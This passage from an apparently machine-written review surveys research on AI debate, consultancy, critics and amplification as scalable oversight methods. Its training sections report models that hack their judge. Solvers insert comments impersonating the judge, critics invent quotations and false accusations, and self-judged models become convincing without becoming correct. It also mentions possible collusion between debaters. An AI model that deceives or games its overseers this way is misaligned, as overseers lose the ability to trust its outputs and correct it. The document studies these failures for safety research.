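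Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to about 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

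The consultant was wrong in about half of the sessions, so the result raises the same issue as the worked example. Rahman and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong consultants. If we combine their figures, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 79%, better than with debate. The two methods would have tied with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the claims a model gets wrong are probably harder to judge. But it suggests that debate's advantage in this study depended on comparing it with an adviser much less reliable than the ones people normally use.

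Carro and colleagues used little-known topics, such as mirror life, and no hidden text. They divided 507 participants among five conditions. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only one of these, in which people read a debate and then judged the claim it was about. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant.

Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The debate group started below chance. If its members had set aside their opinions and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that increase alone would account for more than half of the gain. People may have learned from the debates which answer was right, or mainly become less sure of a wrong one. Either would be useful, but only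 the first supports the claim that judges can recognise the truth.

Most of the model judges had no comparable gain. When Carro and colleagues did not tell the judges what to believe, only GPT-5.2 of the eight models improved significantly. All three small open-weight models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another experiment, they told the judges to start with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. GPT-4o then improved by about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10, but the other commercial models did not improve significantly.

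### Rhetoric and speaking order

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary debates with debates in which one side used a rhetorical trick. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story they had not seen and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Four of the language-model debates, one for each story, had no deliberate tricks. In the other 64, one side used jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or anchoring (fixing an idea in the judge's mind early). The true and false sides used the tricks equally often.

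The overall shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a trick was statistically significant. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which trick is most dangerous. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

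Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference might partly reflect which mysteries were easier to solve.

The study shows that rhetoric can sway judges even when an opponent replies. It doesn't show that debate is worse than the alternatives, because Liu and colleagues did not test a lone adviser using the same rhetorical tricks unchallenged. It also doesn't show that rhetoric helps false claims more than true ones. If both debaters learned the same tricks and gained equally from them, the effects might largely cancel out. The greater danger is that a debater with a weak case would have more reason to learn them.

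### When deferring to the model looks like oversight

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people working with a model scored 75.4% on exam questions, higher than either scored alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* to find out why.

Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they didn't consult the model. If they had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggested that many people instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

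Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%, which is what Bowman's participants scored without help. If, instead of guessing, that person accepts the answers of a model that is right 65.6% of the time, the score rises to roughly 80%. The real figure would be lower because people and models tend to find the same questions easy, but accepting the model's answers could still account for the whole improvement, even if nobody detected an error in its reasoning.

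The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. As the model improves, it learns the answers that people used to supply, and the combined score of person and model approaches the model's score alone. People can't correct any of the model's mistakes on questions beyond their own knowledge.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on long stories, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and conversation length. Those participants didn't have time to read the whole story, so they would rarely have known the answer themselves, and their success may have involved real checking.

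Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly by themselves. In the first, people chose between two answers with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%. People who chatted with it scored 69%, and people who also read a one-turn debate scored 73%, still below the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a GPT-4-written list of things to check. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, while GPT-4 had scored 75%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing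 to contradict it.

Neither experiment tested a full debate, so both are weak evidence against the method. They do show why open consultancy is hard to beat. When a model is usually right, people who try to correct it can easily do worse than people who just agree with it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a frontier model.

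### Which conflicts the designs explain

Differences in the information judges already had explain much of the disagreement. Khan's model judges had no information about the events of an obscure story, so the debaters could tell them a great deal. Carro's commercial models had probably been trained on most of the relevant facts. The people in Carro's study didn't know some of the facts about mirror life that the debaters knew, so they improved even though nobody had hidden a text from them. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to change an existing belief.

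The judge's ability explains some of the rest. In Kenton's and Carro's studies, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was very weak or close to the debaters in ability. These results fit the idea of a testing window, but neither group varied the gap in ability between judge and debaters while keeping everything else the same.

Liu's and Khan's results also conflict. The judges in Liu's detective debates hadn't read the stories, which should have made the test easy, but they were right only about half the time. Khan's human judges were right 88% of the time. Khan's debates used verified quotations and questions on which careful readers agreed, while Liu's used mysteries with a plausible innocent suspect and added rhetorical tricks. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has tested them separately.

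Giving model judges a point of view also had opposite effects in two studies. When Rahman and colleagues assigned GPT-4o the background and beliefs of their human participants, its accuracy after a debate was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without a persona. Carro's judges with assigned beliefs did much worse than those without. Carro and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have overridden the models' knowledge to different degrees, but that explanation is untested. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they also found that debate was no better than consultancy, contrary to all three earlier studies.

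All of these experiments used free-form debate, in which the judge reads a whole exchange of ordinary prose. In the stricter 2018 proposal, the argument was supposed to narrow until the judge had to check only one small claim. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Because the formats differ, neither failures of free-form debate nor successes such as Khan's settle whether the 2018 proposal works.

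## Training models to debate

Experiments with prompted debaters show whether debate helps a judge today, but the 2018 proposal was about what models learn when they are rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues called alignment "a training-time problem" because a model's behaviour and incentives are hard to repair after training. A developer would use only the trained model's first answer, so a test of the proposal has to check whether debate training improves that answer and whether the judge stays reliable while the debaters learn to win.

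Experiments with prompted models can't answer either question. Training can gradually make a model use arguments that it would almost never have produced at the start, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Some of those arguments may trick the judge. In his 2024 talk, Julian Michael said that studies had so far made supervisors more accurate, but the goal was to make the trained models more accurate.

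### Two early attempts

In the first attempt, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on correct answers, and stronger debaters didn't clearly make it more accurate.

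In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They sampled two versions of each speech, played out the rest of the debate, and trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way became repetitive and didn't make the judge more accurate.

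Rebuttals seemed to add little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, neither written in reply to the other. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

Both studies told the debaters which answer to defend, so neither could show whether training improves the answers that a model chooses for itself.

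### The Google DeepMind experiment

The study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 came much closer to the original proposal. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. Each debate had four steps:

1. A solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
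2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It judges each debate eight times.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

The same model plays solver and critic, and it can reason privately before writing in either role. The judge never changes, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

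The study compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. One was plain RLAIF, a method that goes back to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which the judge sees the solution without any criticism. The other rewarded the solver according to the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve.

The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it. Elasky and colleagues found that a prompted critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so prompted debates between untrained copies of the model might have shown little benefit.

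Kenton and colleagues measured the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

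Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If the solver learns to fool the judge, and the judge now accepts 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the solver's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93 but the MCC falls to 0.25.

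Under plain RLAIF, the MCC fell steadily. With a critic, it remained stable for much longer. The highest accuracy that each method reached on held-out problems was as follows:

| What the reward was based on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution (RLAIF) | 72.63% |
| The judge's verdict after a criticism (debate) | 74.74% |
| The answer key | 77.30% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the answer key:

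(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% figure is less certain than the finding that debate outperformed RLAIF. The team ran RLAIF three times and debate four times, but trained on the answer key only once. If the true upper limit were 75.85%, the bottom of the interval they reported, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledged that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

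### Why lasting accuracy matters more than the peak

A gain of two percentage points is small, but comparing peak accuracy makes RLAIF look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the answer key to find the best moment in each run, which a developer training a model on open-ended research couldn't do. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so a developer who trained for too long would lose little.

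A developer could also set aside some questions with known answers and stop training when the judge starts to get them wrong. This works only if those questions resemble the ones that nobody can check.

Under RLAIF, the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver used no such tricks late in training, though it still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

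Kenton and colleagues also trained models on only a fifth of the problems. The models' ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than their mathematical skill did. The researchers suggested that a trick that works on a judge tends to work on any question, while mathematical skills apply to fewer problems. If so, a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour well beyond those questions.

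In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction under both methods, and debate again kept the judge more reliable. This was a mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to override than an aim the model acquired in earlier training.

### What the critic learned

The critic caused as much trouble as the solver. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms became very long, it won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Long criticisms apparently convinced the judge whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising the critic for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Their results were similar at all three limits, but they think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

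One drawback of a word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Balancing the game also took some trial and error. A developer without an answer key would notice a critic that won almost every debate, but might not notice one that fooled the judge less often.

Even with a limit, the critic rarely admitted late in training that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. In a post about the study, the researchers describe criticisms full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The reward produced this behaviour whether the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the best case against every solution.

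The critic became much more dishonest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to its level with the stronger judge. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, an extra reply brought no benefit.

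Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic doesn't have to be honest, because developers will use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This is a reasonable way to design a reward, but the comparison is imperfect because the solver and critic share the same weights, so the model that gives the first answer has also learned to bluff as the critic. The study didn't measure whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive in other work.

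A further experiment suggests that it may be hard to win by telling the truth. The researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to classify them reasonably well, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

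Mathematics is also a favourable subject because every problem has a definite answer, whereas a judge of open-ended work may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. But a mathematical solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, and the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. After the critic exposed an error, the judge might therefore have to solve the problem itself. In the 2018 proposal, it would only have to check the disputed step.

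### When the critic has more freedom

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier in 2026 with smaller models. Their solver and critic were both copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They used competition problems from the MATH dataset and did not impose the strict word limit on criticisms that Google DeepMind later needed.

The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did with the answer key. Meanwhile, in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

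The training method probably explains why the solver kept improving while the judge was rejecting its correct answers. Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more than average, so the solver learns to produce them. If the critic wins every debate, all eight rewards are the same and the solver learns nothing. That may be what went wrong in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

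Wells and colleagues reported only one random seed for each type of training, and they had spent more effort on prompts for debate than for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the solver could already answer most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments). The improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence. The evidence of judge hacking is stronger, because the same pattern appeared more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters, and because Google DeepMind's critic also dominated when it had no word limit.

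Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic earns nothing by being honest about a correct solution, and it speaks last. Google DeepMind's main experiment had both features too, but its tests also showed that debate became less reliable when the critic had no word limit or the judge was weaker. The better results in the main experiment therefore probably depended on both the word limit and the stronger judge.

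### Does the critic need training?

If a critic helps mainly by pointing out errors, an ordinary prompted critic might be enough. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. They imitated the effect of training by sampling many attempts and choosing those that did best with the judge, which let them optimize the solver and the critic separately.

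For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, a total of more than 50,000 texts that cost about $500. A weaker model acted as the judge and scored them. The researchers optimised the solver by favouring the solutions that the judge scored highest, and the critic by favouring the criticisms that lowered a solution's score the most.

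On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy unless the judge also heard a critic. Choosing the most damaging criticisms instead of typical ones made almost no further difference on these problems, visual puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. On the proofs, giving the solver more time to think worked better than adding a debate, and letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

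Competition between two improving players was a large part of the argument for debate. If a fixed critic works as well as a trained one, developers could avoid most of the problems that a trained critic causes. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than plain RLAIF, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver.

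The conflict may come from the difference between selection and training. Selecting the best of many attempts at one question can't teach a solver a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A critic may need to keep learning to expose such tricks. Gould and colleagues also say their result isn't conclusive, because the main experiment used only 28 questions and the method can't detect small benefits.

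Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to a critic: they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The solver learned to hack the judge even faster. Seeing both sides was enough to help the judge in Arnesen's debates about stories, but on these mathematics problems the judge needed a critic to point out errors.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

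In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol theorists designed to handle obfuscated arguments. The prover had to split claims about stories into subclaims for the estimator to assess, and more capable models checked the final subclaim.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was negative or close to zero. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50% even though it could read the story.

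Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in the theory don't match what ordinary training can learn, and that small models aren't the only reason for their result. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, kept the debates short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The first check on any debate experiment is whether the debaters are good enough to debate, and a prover that can't split a claim sensibly fails it. Guan and Hou say that the result doesn't refute the protocol. It is a useful warning that people can prove a good strategy exists without knowing how to train a model to find it.

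### Self-play without an opponent

"Self-play" can also mean that a model judges its own answers and trains on the verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, published in July 2026, Chenyu Zhou trained a small Qwen model this way on primary school mathematics. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the new wrong answers.

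Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 percentage points, and the actual gap was 74. When the model could reason normally and got most answers right, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

No opponent pointed out the errors, so this result isn't evidence against debate. It is closer to Google DeepMind's runs without a critic and confirms that training on a judge's approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

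A simpler remedy may be to have the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's. When Zhou did this, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve, where it would often write down a wrong answer. Future studies of debate should include this remedy as a comparison, especially when the judge is fairly capable. Google DeepMind's judge could solve two-thirds of its problems, so the remedy might have produced some of the same improvement there.

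### The claims of 2018 after training

The central claim was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The results partly support it. A critic made it harder for a solver to win with wrong answers and empty claims of authority, but critics also often won by making false accusations against correct solutions, particularly when the judge was weak or the critic had the last word. Whether the claim holds seems to depend on the rules and the judge, as Irving and colleagues expected.

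Results were worse for the hope that both debaters would be honest at equilibrium. In both reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, critics became less honest as they trained. But the critic in these games received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, whereas in the game proposed in 2018 each debater chooses an answer and can agree with its opponent. Wells and colleagues had trouble with games in which both debaters propose a solution, because the two often gave essentially the same one and then agreed or argued about trivial details. The original hope therefore remains largely untested in debates conducted in language.

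Irving and colleagues anticipated that speaking order might give one side an advantage. They suggested having both sides make their statements simultaneously, repeating the debate with the order reversed, or using a handicap like the extra points the second player receives in Go. Google DeepMind's word limit is a crude handicap. The other two remedies are worth trying next because they would still let the critic explain a complicated error.

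Kenton and colleagues found modest support for the hope that training would stabilize. They matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both improved at first and then stopped improving, with no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to catch lies and start lying again. This doesn't show that the solvers and critics had found the best strategies, because exploration hacking could produce the same pattern.

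The debate-trained model did better on capability than the RLAIF model but peaked 2.6 percentage points below the one trained on the answer key. It also took longer to train, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and half of the training examples went to the critic. A developer would probably accept these drawbacks if the alternative was a model that learned to fool its judge, but nobody has measured them on the work companies most want models to do.

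None of these experiments used human judges, questions about values, tasks without a known answer, or models that already had a hidden aim. Kenton and colleagues warn that two such models could collude to fool the judge, and that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. They plan to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude, so a developer needs some other way to establish that it isn't already.

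## What became of amplification once language models arrived

Researchers eventually ran training experiments that resembled the original debate proposal, but none that resembled the original amplification proposal. They worked on amplification's parts separately. Some split hard tasks into pieces, some had models help human judges, some trained models on AI feedback, and some set many copies of a model to work on one problem.

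### Summarising books from the bottom up

The closest attempt at the whole method came from an OpenAI team that Christiano helped to manage. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the team trained GPT-3 models to summarise entire novels, with feedback from people who had not read them:

1. A simple program cuts a book into sections short enough for the model to read.
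2. People write summaries of some sections, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. People compare pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trains to produce the kind they prefer.
4. The program joins about ten of these summaries together, and the model learns in the same way to summarise the result.
5. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

At step 4, a person has to read only the shorter summaries, because the model has already read the sections. If people had needed to read the whole book first, each piece of feedback would have cost over 50 times as much.

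The team tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

Splitting the books caused some of the mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal. People judging the next level up compared each summary only with the text it summarized, so they could not notice such mistakes. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level because they contained the errors from every level below, as Christiano had feared.

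Training on the upper levels didn't solve the problem. A model trained on only the first group of sections, and on the summary that joined them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected this was partly because the model wrote different summaries after each round of training, so the upper levels received text unlike anything they had trained on.

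"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" described its method as a version of iterated amplification, but the method left out two parts. A program split every book in the same way, so the model never had to choose the subtasks. The method also didn't include training a model to summarise a book in one go, partly because the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Amplification needs that step to begin another round.

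### Splitting questions with language models

After its trials with volunteers, Ought tried decomposition with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved Elicit's answers about scientific papers. A developer starts with a crude way of splitting the task and runs it on papers with known answers. They then find the step that went wrong, rewrite it or split it further, and try again.

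| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants stuck to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, although the placebo descriptions came from only 20 trials, and they may not have come from careful reasoning. On the easier task of deciding whether a trial used a placebo, accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. The developers had copied their own way of thinking, which was to list the groups of patients and ask whether any of them received a placebo, but nearly all of the improvement came from asking one simple question about every paragraph. A rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on this task, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

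Most of the original system's failures came from looking at the wrong paragraph. Splitting the task helped it use a long document, which is less of an advantage now that some models can read millions of tokens at once, as *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes. The developer also did the splitting and could always check the results against the right answers, which wouldn't be possible on the questions amplification is meant for.

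Anthropic researchers tested whether a model could split questions into subquestions itself. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a model closely related to Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One asked whether two bands had the same number of members, which can be split into a question about each band. The researchers compared splitting with chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. In the strictest version of splitting, the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question.

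They also tested whether the written reasoning accurately described how the model reached its answer. They put mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and added misleading hints to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after mistakes in the reasoning | Accuracy lost with misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after seeing examples | 79.7% | – | 10.5 points |
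| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions answered together | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Answering subquestions separately made the reasoning a much better guide to the answer, which would help anyone trying to supervise the model. But it improved accuracy by only 2.1 points over direct answers, while chain of thought improved it by 6.3. In theory, amplification needs only a small gain in each round, but a developer who wants a more capable model will prefer chain of thought, which gives the larger gain and doesn't require splitting the question.

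Combining the answers to subquestions is a separate difficulty. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time.

### What AI critics caught and what they invented

Amplification can also help people judge a model's work. One of the simplest forms of help is a critic that points out flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this at OpenAI. People looked for flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, a summary of one story's setting described a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that it was in the video game Minecraft.

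People who saw eight critiques written by a model reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They might have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers judged about the same share of the reported flaws to be valid, 71% with help and 73% without. The critiques were therefore useful, but people still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

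Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85% of the summaries from the weakest models but in fewer than 70% of those from the strongest. Even when a larger model's summary had a flaw, critics found it harder to write something useful about it. But models' skill as critics grew faster with size than this difficulty did, so larger models were better at criticising their own work. The pattern was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

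They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. The gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. This is a problem for any method that relies on AI assistance, because a model's ability to detect a flaw doesn't help a person if the model doesn't explain it.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic for a harder task, reviewing computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the critic, a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and then rated critiques of it, knowing which bugs a critique should find. CriticGPT caught more of these hidden bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred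 CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more nonexistent ones, and nobody knew which balance would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they were able to filter out some of its mistakes.

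The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. The comparison exaggerates the benefit to reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

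McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models but found it too expensive to train one to test this. They pointed out that a critic could introduce consistent errors, which training might reinforce. They also called critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling. A further step would use another AI to help people judge the critic, and they didn't know when that would become worthwhile.

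### Constitutional AI compared with amplification

Constitutional AI trains a model with a short list of written principles and the model's own judgments. Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as a way to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful replies. The first stage improves the model's answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and answers it.
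2. The model criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. It rewrites the answer, then repeats the criticism and rewriting with other principles, for four revisions in all.
4. A new model learns to give the revised answers directly.

The second stage is RLAIF:

1. The new model writes two replies to each request.
2. Another model decides which reply is less harmful, again using a principle drawn at random.
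3. A preference model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful replies were.
4. The assistant trains to earn high scores from the preference model.

Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it rarely dodged sensitive questions. With too much training, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The critiques in the first stage were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite made little difference.

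The first stage resembles one round of amplification. The model does extra work to improve an answer, and a new model learns to produce the improved answer without that work. But the two methods differ in most other ways:

| | Iterated amplification | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who improves the answer | A person with several copies of the model | One model following a written principle |
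| How | Splitting the question and combining the replies | Criticising and rewriting the whole answer |
| Number of rounds | Many, each starting from a better model | One pass through each stage |
| What sets the standard | The person's choices in splitting and combining | The 16 principles as a model interprets them, plus human labels for helpfulness |
| Intended tasks | Questions that nobody could answer or judge alone | Requests where people can judge the replies |

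The last row matters most for judging the evidence. Crowd workers could read a reply and decide whether it was harmful, so Bai and colleagues had a good way to check their results. They showed that a model can apply a familiar standard to far more examples than people could label, but they didn't test whether AI feedback stays reliable when people can't check it. They say AI supervision works only if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and it still has the intended goals. Constitutional AI assumes these conditions, which amplification was meant to secure.

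### Do many copies do better than one?

Amplification can improve a model only if several copies working together do better than a single copy. The simplest way to use more copies is to have each one attempt the whole task, then pick the best attempt. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of the problems in one attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one was right for 79.0% of the problems. A selection system that criticised and compared the attempts, without access to the hidden tests, scored 76.4%. It therefore recovered most of the possible gain:

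(76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0) ≈ 0.78

The 79.0% figure also means that all eight attempts failed on about a fifth of the problems, and better selection can't help with those. This happened because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 67% chance of success, eight attempts would almost always include a right one.

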